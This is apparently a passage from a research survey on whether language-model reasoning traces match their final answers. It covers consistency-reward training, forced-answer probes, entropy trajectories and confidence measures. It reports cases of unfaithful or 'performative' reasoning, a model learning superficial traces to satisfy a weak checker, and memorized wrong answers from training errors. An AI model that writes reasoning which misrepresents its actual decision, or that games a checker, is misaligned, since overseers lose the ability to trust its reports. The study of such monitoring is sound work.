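The usual remedy is to reward agreement between the trace and the answer. Lin and colleagues' method, CLARity, first rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time. In a second stage, a separate 7-billion-parameter model identifies which options each trace supports. The output loses a point if these differ from the final answer or if the trace supports no clear option. On the legal questions, this reduced the mismatch rate from 31% to 6%. Compared with standard training, accuracy was slightly lower on the legal questions (56.4% against 58.5%) but higher on the medical questions (66.2% against 63.6%).

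The checker has to be good enough to detect mismatches. Of the mismatches that DeepSeek-V3 found, a checker with 0.5 billion parameters detected 21%, one with 1.5 billion detected 40%, and one with 7 billion detected 94%. When Lin and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter checker in training, the model learned to write simple, superficial traces that the checker could easily read. A checker based on fixed text patterns also led to short traces and lowered accuracy by 11.4%.

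Without the first stage, even the 7-billion-parameter checker encouraged thin reasoning. In the resulting trace for the equipment question, the claim that A and C are correct appears near the start, followed by a sentence on each option. The trace matches the final answer but reads like a justification for a choice already made.

A contradiction can also move from the final answer into the trace. In the printed output from the full CLARity method, the trace states that the ownership agreement must be in writing but then marks option D, which states the same requirement, as incorrect. The checker finds no mismatch because it compares only the trace's verdicts with the final answer, and D is incorrect in both.

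Other methods differ in which outputs they reward. Zhang and colleagues calculate

$$\text{Reward} = \text{Result} \times (1 + 0.5 \times \text{Consistency}) + 0.5 \times \text{Format},$$

where each term on the right is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A well-formatted output earns 2 points if it is right and consistent, 1.5 if it is right but inconsistent, and 0.5 if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore gains nothing from a matching trace. Huang and colleagues' method, ACRE, gives its highest bonus when the model chooses the right answer both before and after they shuffle the options. It raised consistency on MathVista from 81.3% to 87.5%.

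Jia and colleagues have a judge rank only the outputs with right answers, and shift reward toward those with better reasoning. Mismatches on wrong answers almost disappeared as well, even though the judge didn't rank those outputs. On multiple-choice questions, outputs that were both wrong and mismatched made up 13.4% of the total after outcome-only training and 1.8% with the ranking method. The model seems to have learned to be consistent in general. If only the mismatches on right answers had disappeared, a mismatch would have become a better sign of error.

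More consistency doesn't always mean better reasoning. Cao and colleagues normally reward consistency using a small classifier trained for the purpose. When they replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, mismatches became rarer on a set of visual perception questions, but accuracy fell from 78.2% to 75.3%, and the share of outputs that were wrong but consistent rose from 19.0% to 22.1%.

### What a mismatch flag is worth

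These experiments let us calculate how well a mismatch identifies wrong answers before and after training for consistency. In the earlier counts from Lin and colleagues, 41.6% of wrong answers and 23.1% of right ones had a mismatch after standard training. A mismatch therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 1.8, the ratio of these two rates (the likelihood ratio). The chance of an error is 42% for all answers and 56% for those with a mismatch.

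If $t$ is the mismatch rate among wrong answers and $f$ is the rate among right ones, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + t - f}{2}.$$

This gives the 0.59 mentioned earlier.

After consistency training, mismatches appeared in 82 of 922 wrong answers and 42 of 1,192 right ones. The likelihood ratio rises to 2.5, and an answer with a mismatch has a 66% chance of being wrong. But the AUROC falls to 0.53, because only 9% of wrong answers have a mismatch. The likelihood ratio is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8 to 3.6, because only 124 mismatches remain.

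After the consistency training, the number of errors was almost the same, but the number of wrong answers with a matching trace rose from 513 to 840. Someone who relied on mismatches to find errors would therefore have missed many more of them.

The same calculation is possible for two of the image studies:

| Study and questions | Training | Mismatch rate, wrong answers | Mismatch rate, right answers | Likelihood ratio | AUROC |
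|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, legal | Outcome only | 41.6% | 23.1% | 1.8 | 0.59 |
| Lin and colleagues, legal | With consistency reward | 8.9% | 3.5% | 2.5 | 0.53 |
| Jia and colleagues, multiple choice | Before training | 7.3% | 4.6% | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Jia and colleagues, multiple choice | Outcome only | 30.4% | 12.5% | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| Jia and colleagues, multiple choice | With ranking reward | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8 | 0.51 |
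| Jia and colleagues, open answer | Outcome only | 20.9% | 7.0% | 3.0 | 0.57 |
| Cao and colleagues, PuzzleVQA | Outcome only | 14.7% | 17.1% | 0.9 | 0.49 |
| Cao and colleagues, PuzzleVQA | With consistency reward | 4.0% | 3.7% | 1.1 | 0.50 |

In Jia and colleagues' experiment, outcome-only training made the flag more useful because it produced more mismatches, mainly on wrong answers. On PuzzleVQA, however, a mismatch was, if anything, a slight sign that the answer was right. A flag that works for one model and task could therefore be useless or misleading for another.

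Two other results look much better, but both need caution. Combining Huang and colleagues' figures for Video-R1-7B with the model's 62.9% accuracy on MMVU gives an AUROC of about 0.73. This calculation counts every case of correct reasoning with a wrong answer as a mismatch, and such cases may be harder to detect without the answer key.

Cao and colleagues' breakdown for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, a set of competition problems with images, gives 0.76. However, mismatches make up 60.7% of outputs in that breakdown, compared with 15.8% in their main results for the same model and questions. The higher figure may include unfinished outputs, which have no conclusion to compare and are usually wrong. A simple check for missing answers would also catch unfinished outputs.

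### Answer thrashing

In one case, researchers linked a mismatch to a specific error in the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes traces from training that switch back and forth between two answers. Anthropic calls this "answer thrashing".

In the printed example, the model calculates the area of a triangle. It correctly derives 24 in the trace, but repeatedly writes 48 as the answer and then corrects it. At one point it writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident." In the response after the trace, the model derives 24 again but gives 48 as the final answer.

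The training data listed the wrong answer for this problem, so the model had earned more reward for 48 than for 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with such errors. Its researchers traced the answer 48 to a feature (a pattern of activity inside the model) that promotes writing "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A tool that translates the model's internal activations into words produced a description of a familiar geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. These results suggest that the model had memorized the wrong answer.

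Anthropic did not see such distressed behavior in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published two months later, also has a section on answer thrashing.

Whether this counts as uncertainty depends on the definition. Just before the model writes its answer, it may give 24 and 48 similar probabilities. The answer entropy would then be close to 1 bit, the same as for a model with no information about which of the two is right. But here the calculation consistently gives 24 and the memorized answer is consistently 48, so the entropy comes from a conflict between two firm tendencies, not from a lack of information.

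Changing the numbers in the problem could test whether the answer came from memory. If the area became 30 and the model still wrote 48, memory would be the likely cause.

The conflict is easy to see in this example because the memorized answer is wrong and the trace repeatedly contradicts it. If the training data had listed the right answer, the model could have memorized that instead and given it even after a faulty trace. That mismatch would have a correct final answer, much like those Cao and colleagues found on PuzzleVQA.

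## Following the answer through the trace

A model can change its answer several times while writing a trace and still end with a trace and an answer that agree. A mismatch check at the end misses these changes. Researchers can detect them by tracking the answer as the trace grows, and can also test whether written hesitation accompanies real uncertainty. It often does, but less reliably than a reader might assume.

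### Three ways to track an answer

The most direct way to follow the answer is to interrupt the model and make it answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual procedure for these forced answers. The experimenter cuts the trace after a step, adds the end-of-trace marker and the opening words of an answer, and lets the model complete the answer. Repeating this after every step gives a series of answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning.

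A forced answer can be copied from the shortened trace, so *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) checks whether the correct answer already appears there. If it doesn't, the model reached that answer without writing it down.

A forced answer can also differ from the answer the model would give if it kept working. Halfway through a long multiplication, the forced answer may be a guess even if nearly every continuation would reach the right product. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) lets the model finish its reasoning from each point and studies the spread of the resulting answers. That spread also reflects uncertainty about the reasoning still to come, which forced answers leave out.

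Another way is to measure the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each position. This needs no extra text, but the entropy reflects uncertainty about wording as well as about the answer. For example, a model may give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities even when it would almost always reach the same answer after either word.

Finally, a probe can predict the model's answer from its internal activations without interrupting its reasoning. Researchers need access to those activations and a set of finished traces to train the probe on.

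### A worked series

The table gives invented forced answers to a four-option question, as probabilities, at six points in a trace.

| Point | Text so far supports | A | B | C | D | Shift | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | 1.85 |
| 1 | Nothing yet | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 2 | B | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.02 |
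| 3 | B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.02 |
| 4 | C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 5 | C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

The shift is the total variation between one point and the next, a measure that runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change):

$$J_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|p_{k+1}(a) - p_k(a)\bigr|.$$

The total variation from point 0 to point 1 is half of 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05, or 0.20. The five shifts add up to 1.40, but the total variation between the first and last points is 0.75, so the directness is 0.75 / 1.40, or 0.54. A directness of 1 would mean that the probabilities never reversed direction. The leading answer changes twice, from A to B to C. With a threshold of 0.8, the model commits to C at point 3, because C's probability stays at or above 0.8 from there on.

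At point 3 the text still supports B, but the model would already answer C. This mismatch occurs midway through the trace and is gone by point 4. Entropy doesn't reveal the change in answer because it is the same at points 2 and 3.

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) introduced these measures and showed that the problem with entropy also arises in practice. They tested 16 open-weight models on grade-school arithmetic, competition algebra and science questions. Every 16 tokens, they sampled 16 continuations and counted the answers. Two models' traces for the same question could have similar entropy throughout but differ in which answer was most common and whether that answer was correct.

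Some of the measured movement must be noise. If two answers are equally likely and nothing changes between checkpoints, two samples of 16 will still differ by 0.14 on average. Uncertain models therefore appear to move more even when their answer probabilities stay the same. This may partly explain why the most accurate combinations of model and task (78.8% correct) showed less movement and fewer changes in the leading answer than those with the shortest traces (18.6% correct).

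### Reasoning Theater

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares probes and forced answers with what a reader could infer from the text. It tests two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), on questions with four answer options. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond.

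Their probe weighs the activations from every token so far and gives a probability for each option. They trained it on MMLU traces cut at random points so it would work at any stage. For the forced answers, they ended the trace early and read the model's probabilities for the four letters. The third method was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same partial trace and predicted which option the model would choose. They told it to rely on the text instead of solving the question, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning.

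The best probe for R1 predicted the model's final answer correctly 88.0% of the time on unseen MMLU questions, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe scored 31.9%, and the attention probe scored 28.2%, close to chance, when trained on random labels. Without retraining, the MMLU probes reached 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS.

On MMLU, both probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could tell which option the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. They measure this by comparing how fast the accuracy of each method rises along the trace:

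| Model and questions | Difference in slope, probe and monitor | Difference in slope, forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap between easy and hard questions is large for R1, but for GPT-OSS the figure on hard questions is still more than half the figure on easy ones. The monitor was also at a disadvantage because it could decline to choose, while the other methods always named an option. A slight leaning toward the eventual answer is enough for a forced answer to count as a success, but the monitor might reasonably return "N/A" in that case.

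But slight leanings can't explain the whole gap. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one of these traces, the question was what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in B hardly changed.

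The text and the model's current answer therefore disagree most on easy questions, where the model is most certain. We would expect the opposite if mismatches expressed uncertainty. A mismatch midway through a trace may mean that the model has already settled on an answer that the text doesn't yet reflect.

Smaller models relied more on the trace. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the probe's accuracy on MMLU started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a question one model can answer from memory may require another to reason.

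They also ended R1's MMLU traces once the probe reached 95% confidence, which kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Similarly, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, reasoning about future events mainly increased the model's confidence in an answer it already favored. When forced to answer without reasoning, the model gave the same answer it most often gave freely on 67% of questions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those used in training, but it concentrated more probability on the leading answer on two-thirds of questions.

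### Written hesitation

If a model writes "wait" or "let me reconsider" while the probe shows steady confidence, the hesitation is probably stylistic. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark every step where a trace backtracked, reconsidered or reached a sudden realization. According to their abstract, these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts of belief.

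The counts support a weaker claim, that such turns are about twice as common in less confident traces. R1 made 0.020 of them per step in the 215 traces with steady high confidence, compared with 0.045 in the others. Backtracking alone was rare in both, at 0.001 and 0.003. For GPT-OSS, the total rates were 0.053 and 0.096. R1's two total rates, combined with its overall rate of 0.038, imply that about one in seven of its turns still occurred in traces where the probe never fell below 90%.

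The comparison doesn't directly test whether the model's belief shifted either. It separates traces by whether confidence stayed high, so a trace that began at 85% and barely moved would count among the less confident ones. Harder questions could also produce more doubt and more second thoughts, even if no particular "wait" marks a change in belief.

In a separate test, Boppana and colleagues looked for shifts of at least 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after such a shift as in other stretches. GPT-OSS reconsidered after 59% of shifts, compared with 35% of stretches without a shift. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no clear pattern, and GPT-OSS reconsidered less often after a shift. The results also depended on the size of the shift and the number of steps, and the researchers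 conclude that there is no consistent local relationship between shifts and reconsiderations.

In some cases, a written correction does come with a real change in the expected answer. On a question about Python 3, R1's probe first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. After the difference between the two versions came up in the trace, the text and the probe both switched to another option.

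Written hesitation is therefore some evidence of uncertainty, but a single "wait" is weak evidence. A lack of hesitation doesn't guarantee confidence either, because most steps contain none even in the less confident traces.

### Entropy along the trace

Tracking token entropy doesn't require a probe for the answer. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) turned it into an "uncertainty trace profile", which summarizes how uncertainty changes over a trace. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems.

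At each token they calculated three quantities for both the next token and the eventual final answer, which gives six series per trace. The first was entropy, and the second was $p(1-p)$, which is largest when the probability $p$ of the chosen token is one half. The third was the squared size of the gradient of $p$ with respect to the model's parameters, which they used to estimate how poorly the training data inform the prediction.

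They reduced each series to five features: its averages over the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and $r^2$, which measures how closely the series follows that line. They then trained a logistic regression on the 30 features to predict whether the answer was right. The table compares its AUROC with that of Self-Certainty, an earlier score based on how far the token probabilities are from uniform.

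| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The profiles work well on GSM8K but perform near chance for two of the models on ProntoQA. They also have an advantage over Self-Certainty, a fixed formula, because Grünefeld and colleagues trained a separate classifier on graded answers for each model and question set.

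With only the first 300 tokens, the best AUROC on GSM8K was 0.801. This may not count as early detection, because 300 tokens could be most of the trace for a small model on grade-school arithmetic. In Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' study, which included GSM8K, traces from the most accurate combinations of model and task averaged 240 tokens.

Uncertainty was generally higher in incorrect traces and fell less steeply. *ERR+* (2026) reports the same difference in large reasoning models solving mathematics problems, where average token entropy fell sharply in correct traces and stayed high in incorrect ones. Linearity was less consistent, as correct traces followed a straight line more closely than incorrect ones in Llama 3.1 but less closely in the reasoning models.

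Unlike the others, the gradient measure for the final answer was lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Grünefeld and colleagues interpret this as the model taking poorly supported steps toward an answer that resembles its training data. If so, a model can be uncertain about its steps even when the wrong answer they lead to is familiar.

Individual peaks in uncertainty are hard to interpret. In one trace, Qwen 3 correctly calculated probabilities of 50% and 25% for two outcomes of rolling a die. It then took "how much more likely" to mean a ratio instead of a difference and answered 200% instead of 25%. Uncertainty peaked where the model chose the ratio, at about 2.4 times the surrounding average. But many earlier steps also had peaks, and the largest were at the start of the trace and the heading of the final answer.

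### Steady falls and early commitments

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, measured the entropy of the answer instead of the next token. After each step, Zhao sampled five short completions, extracted their answers and calculated the entropy $H_k$ of the spread. A trace is "monotone" if entropy never rises by more than a small tolerance:

$$H_{k+1} \le H_k + 0.01 \quad \text{for every step } k.$$

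On 300 GSM8K problems, Qwen2.5-7B got 68.8% right when entropy fell monotonically along the trace and 46.8% when it didn't. The total fall in entropy barely correlated with correctness (−0.06). Zhao concludes that the shape of the fall matters more than its size. In three repeat runs, however, the gap averaged 9.1 points, less than half of the original 22.

The gap was 11.5 points on the full GSM8K test set (93.2% against 81.7%) and 33.3 points on 500 problems from MATH (63.7% against 30.4%). Overall accuracy works out to about 89% on the full GSM8K set, compared with 63% on the 300 problems drawn from it. The difference is too large to be due to chance, so the runs probably differed in something besides the number of problems.

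A rise in entropy detects errors less well than these gaps suggest. Treating it as a warning gives an AUROC of about 0.59 on the 300 problems, 0.63 on full GSM8K and 0.64 on MATH. The mismatch flag in Lin and colleagues' legal experiment also had an AUROC of about 0.59. When Zhao measured the error rate across all levels of coverage on the 300 problems, ranking answers from shortest trace to longest did about as well as monotonicity.

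Length could also affect monotonicity. With five samples, a single stray answer can make entropy appear to rise, and a longer trace has more chances for this to happen. Zhao found that monotonicity still correlated with correctness after controlling for length, at 0.179. The measure also can't detect a confident change of answer. The worked series above is monotone even though its leading answer changes twice.

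Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, asked when failure becomes visible in a trace. They compared classifiers that predicted failure from token uncertainty in the first 128 to 2,048 tokens with classifiers that used the whole trace. When an early part predicts failure better, they call the pattern "committed failure", in which the model settles on a wrong path and later tokens add only noise. When the whole trace predicts failure best, they call it "persistent uncertainty".

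Among 23 combinations of model and question set, they classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent. They defined the committed cases as those where the early part of the trace did better than the whole, so finding this in all 14 is not the strong confirmation they present it as. The pooled advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, and choosing the best of several early cutoffs tends to inflate it. A few individual cases are stronger, including Gemma 4 31B on programming problems.

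The distinction is still useful because sampling agreement can expose persistent uncertainty but not an early commitment that recurs in every run. On GPQA-Diamond, sampling agreement detected failures far better than token uncertainty from one trace, scoring about 0.78 against 0.42 on the same scale. Combining the two added 0.026 to 0.045, but with only 198 questions, each of these gains could be due to chance.

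### Confidence that the text does not show

A model's activations might contain uncertainty that its text leaves out. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why this matters. Asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled 32B model wrote in its trace that it would go with Freddie Keppard but was "not entirely confident". Its final answer named Fred Hager, with no sign of doubt. A user who saw only the answer would have missed both the mismatch and the doubt written in the trace.

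Yao and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They report that probe accuracy fell from 54.5% to 34.4% after one model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, and rose from 68.1% to 70.8% after a different model received both supervised training and reinforcement learning. They conclude that some kinds of training remove information about uncertainty from the activations.

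Their figures can't support this. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' own accuracies on TriviaQA, the question set used for the probes, which is the score a probe would get by always predicting "correct". One model answered 15.5% of the questions correctly, and its probe also scored 15.5%, although always predicting "wrong" would have scored 84.5%. Either the probes learned nothing or the table contains the wrong results.

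Other studies give better reason to think that activations contain such information. Chen, Hu and Hong (2026), in *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a predictor on internal signals about whether each reasoning step was true. Using it to choose between reasoning paths gave better results than taking the most common answer from several runs. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* examined 119 cases in which a forecast changed but the written reasoning didn't mention the cause, and found that the probe's output still moved with the forecast.

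Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the wording of a trace matches the model's internal confidence. They gave each step a decisiveness score $D$ from 0 to 1, using a judge model that rates how certain the wording sounds, and an internal confidence score $C$ on the same scale. The match for one step is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|.$$

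They calculated $C$ in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities combined with activations, and from how often the model wrote a consistent step when resampled. Across seven models and five question sets, the overall match was mostly between 0.64 and 0.79.

Those scores can overstate how well a model's wording reflects its confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives 0.5 as the score when the two are unrelated, which is right for a model that always sounds certain while its confidence varies evenly between 0 and 1. But a model that always used wording rated 0.5 would score 0.75 under the same conditions, even though its wording would never change with its confidence.

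Correlations avoid this problem, but they depend heavily on how one measures internal confidence, and so does any conclusion about whether a model words its confidence faithfully. Across whole traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.631 with the measure from token probabilities, but only at 0.104 with the measure from repeated sampling. The token measure partly reflects word choice, which tends to raise its correlation with decisiveness.

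Gani and colleagues also compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The arrows in the table run from the ordinary model to the reasoning version. SuperGPQA contains graduate-level questions.

| Model and questions | Decisiveness of wording | Confidence, with activations | Confidence, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME | 0.793 → 0.634 | 0.882 → 0.881 | 0.775 → 0.842 |
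| Llama 3.1 8B, SuperGPQA | 0.804 → 0.463 | 0.841 → 0.888 | 0.739 → 0.787 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AIME | 0.974 → 0.750 | 0.943 → 0.927 | 0.964 → 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SuperGPQA | 0.959 → 0.584 | 0.911 → 0.925 | 0.909 → 0.822 |

The reasoning versions sounded much less certain, yet in Llama, internal confidence stayed the same or rose. In Qwen, confidence measured from token probabilities fell, but by much less than the wording suggests. Models can evidently learn hesitant phrasing from example traces without an equal drop in internal confidence.

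This limits what Boppana and colleagues' result can show. Traces with more second thoughts tend to be less confident than other traces from the same model, but a model that writes "wait" more often than another may just have learned a different style. Asking for honest wording doesn't help much either, since prompts designed to improve the match left the average score almost unchanged.

### Passing through the right answer

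Some traces reach the right answer partway through and then end with a wrong one. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues call this an "escape" if the right answer led from the start and a "failed rescue" if it took the lead later. They connect both with overthinking, in which further reasoning makes an answer worse.

A model that gives the right answer partway through its reasoning may only have been guessing. If a model has no idea which of four options is right, and an experimenter forces it to answer at nine points before the end, nine independent guesses will include the right option at least once 92% of the time. Real forced answers tend to persist from one point to the next, which lowers this figure, but an occasional correct answer is still very weak evidence that the model knew it. Rerunning the whole question doesn't settle whether the model knew, because a hard question will produce lucky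 guesses each time.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for the exact token at which a mathematical solution goes wrong. It compares continuations sampled just before that token with those sampled just after it. When the researchers removed the token, at least one of 64 continuations reached the right answer for every trace they tested. But a model with a 5% chance of success on each try would get at least one right answer 96% of the time. The result shows that the model could still solve the problem at that point, but not that it was likely to.

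A stronger sign that the model had some knowledge of the answer would be a high probability on the right option at several points in a row, with most continuations from those points also reaching it. Even then, a confident mistake could have happened to favor the right option. It helps to compare how often traces that end wrong pass through the right option and through each of the other wrong options. If they pass through the right one much more often, the model probably had some knowledge of the answer. If the rates are similar, guessing is enough to explain it.

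Whether the model lost a good answer or moved between guesses matters less for measuring uncertainty, because its answer was unsettled either way. It does matter to anyone who wants to stop the trace early, because stopping at a lucky guess won't improve accuracy on other questions.

### Information that a model may not use

A probe can find the final answer in a model's activations even if the model isn't using that information. The model usually answers easy questions correctly, so a probe that seems to detect the model's choice might instead detect which option the question's facts best support. The low score with random labels shows that the probe can't learn arbitrary answers, but it doesn't rule this out. Testing the probe only on questions that the model eventually gets wrong would be a better check.

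Forced answers show that the model can act on the information when interrupted, but the interruption may also prompt a decision it hadn't yet made. In the distilled 14B and 32B models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probes ended up close to perfect. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may depend too heavily on the calculation under way, and so be plausible but different from the answer the model would otherwise reach.

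An experimenter could test this more directly by changing the activations early in the trace so that the probe reads C instead of B, then letting the model continue. If the final answer changed to C, the model was probably using what the probe detected. If it still answered B, the probe may have found information that had no effect on the answer. Boppana and colleagues didn't run this experiment, so their results show that the answer is often predictable early, but not that the model has already decided.

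## Comparison with standard confidence measures

Standard confidence scores don't measure whether a reasoning trace supports its answer, but the trace still affects them. The trace makes token probability a poor guide to errors, while sampling agreement usually remains useful. Researchers disagree about how more reasoning affects a model's stated confidence.

### Answer-token probability

The simplest score is $p(a \mid x, r)$, the product of the answer's token probabilities after the trace. Longer answers therefore get lower scores. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a one-token answer scores 0.90 and a four-token answer scores 0.66. Perplexity corrects for length by averaging the log-probabilities. Both scores need only one run and almost no extra computation, but they require access to token probabilities.

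Welch and colleagues measured how reasoning affects these scores in open-weight models that take images as well as text. They ran four models with and without a prompt to reason step by step. They also compared Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answered directly, with a Thinking version trained to reason. The questions covered pet breeds, general knowledge about images (OK-VQA), expert-level exam material (MMMU-Pro-Vision) and mathematics (MathVista).

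The main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It compares how much errors fall when answers are discarded, least confident first, with how much they would fall under a perfect ranking. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The arrows run from the Instruct version to the Thinking version.

| Question set | Token probability | Sampling agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.710 → 0.120 | 0.525 → 0.223 |
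| OK-VQA | 0.525 → 0.110 | 0.436 → 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 → 0.357 | 0.107 → 0.455 |
| MathVista | 0.432 → 0.011 | 0.345 → 0.767 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on MathVista from 63.6% to 80.3%, but token probability became useless for finding the remaining errors. Agreement became much more useful on two of the four datasets. Agreement got worse on pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, so it isn't as robust as Welch and colleagues suggest.

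They attribute the damage to the answer already being present or implied in the trace. To test this, they masked every mention of the model's answer in the trace and recalculated that answer's probability. On 3,900 OK-VQA questions, this raised the ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model scored without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers were identical in all three versions with a trace, so changes in accuracy can't explain the improvement. The test worked less well on MathVista, where random masking made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it removed parts of the calculation.

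Reasoning also changed which score was best calibrated. The table covers four models on four question sets, with averages calculated from the individual results. The self-rating comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

| Score | Average ECE without reasoning | Average ECE with reasoning | Best without reasoning | Best with reasoning |
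|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.25 | 0.32 | 13 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Self-rating | 0.34 | 0.33 | 3 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

In the remaining setting with reasoning, token probability and agreement tied. Agreement was better calibrated with reasoning in all 16 settings, but its average error of 0.24 is still large, about the same as that of token probability without reasoning.

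The same inflation makes mismatches rare on confident errors, because a model that assigns its conclusion a probability of 99% almost never gives a different answer, whether or not the conclusion is correct. A mismatch detector will therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how certain a model can be even when its runs disagree. Qwen2.5-7B answered each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 64 times. On 69 questions set aside for the test, when a run's answer differed from the most common one for that question, the model typically favored the letter it chose over the next most likely letter by at least 780 million to one. The odds were above 22,000 to one in about three-quarters of these runs.

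The runs gave different answers, but each run's answer was nearly certain once its reasoning was written. A mismatch check can't detect this between-trace uncertainty. The result comes from one small model without special training in reasoning, and an attempt to repeat it on a second model failed for technical reasons.

Token probability already identifies mismatches that occur because the model sampled an unlikely answer, and these are much of what a mismatch flag would add. It can also distinguish matching answers with 60% probability from those with 99%, which the flag can't. So when token probabilities are available, the flag is mainly useful for mismatches that don't come from uncertainty.

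Averaging over the whole trace doesn't solve the problems with token probability as a confidence measure. In Bahuguna's study, responses averaged 602 tokens, and the average entropy was 0.2232 nats with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, so the average mostly measured uncertainty about wording. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used peak token entropy to detect errors in the traces of a Qwen3-4B thinking model, with an AUROC of 0.308, which means that faulty traces tended to look more certain than sound ones. A probe worked equally well on the thinking and ordinary versions of the model.

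*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports a similar reversal in Qwen3-8B. In a formula for predicting whether an answer is correct, the answer's log-probability had a positive weight with reasoning off (0.129) and a negative weight with reasoning on (−0.176). The formula also included five other signals, so the negative weight doesn't prove that a high probability alone would predict errors. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes.

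### Sampling agreement and semantic entropy

Sampling agreement requires only the final answers, so it works with any model, but the model has to generate several full traces. Welch and colleagues used ten, which can run in parallel to save time but still use about ten times as many tokens as a single trace.

Another difficulty is that free-form answers can express the same thing in different words. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before calculating their entropy. Suppose ten runs give "New York City" four times, "NYC" twice, "New York" once, "Boston" twice and "Philadelphia" once. Counted as five different answers, they have an entropy of 2.12 bits. Grouping the three names for New York City gives shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, which lowers the entropy to 1.16 bits. The grouping requires another model, which can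 make mistakes.

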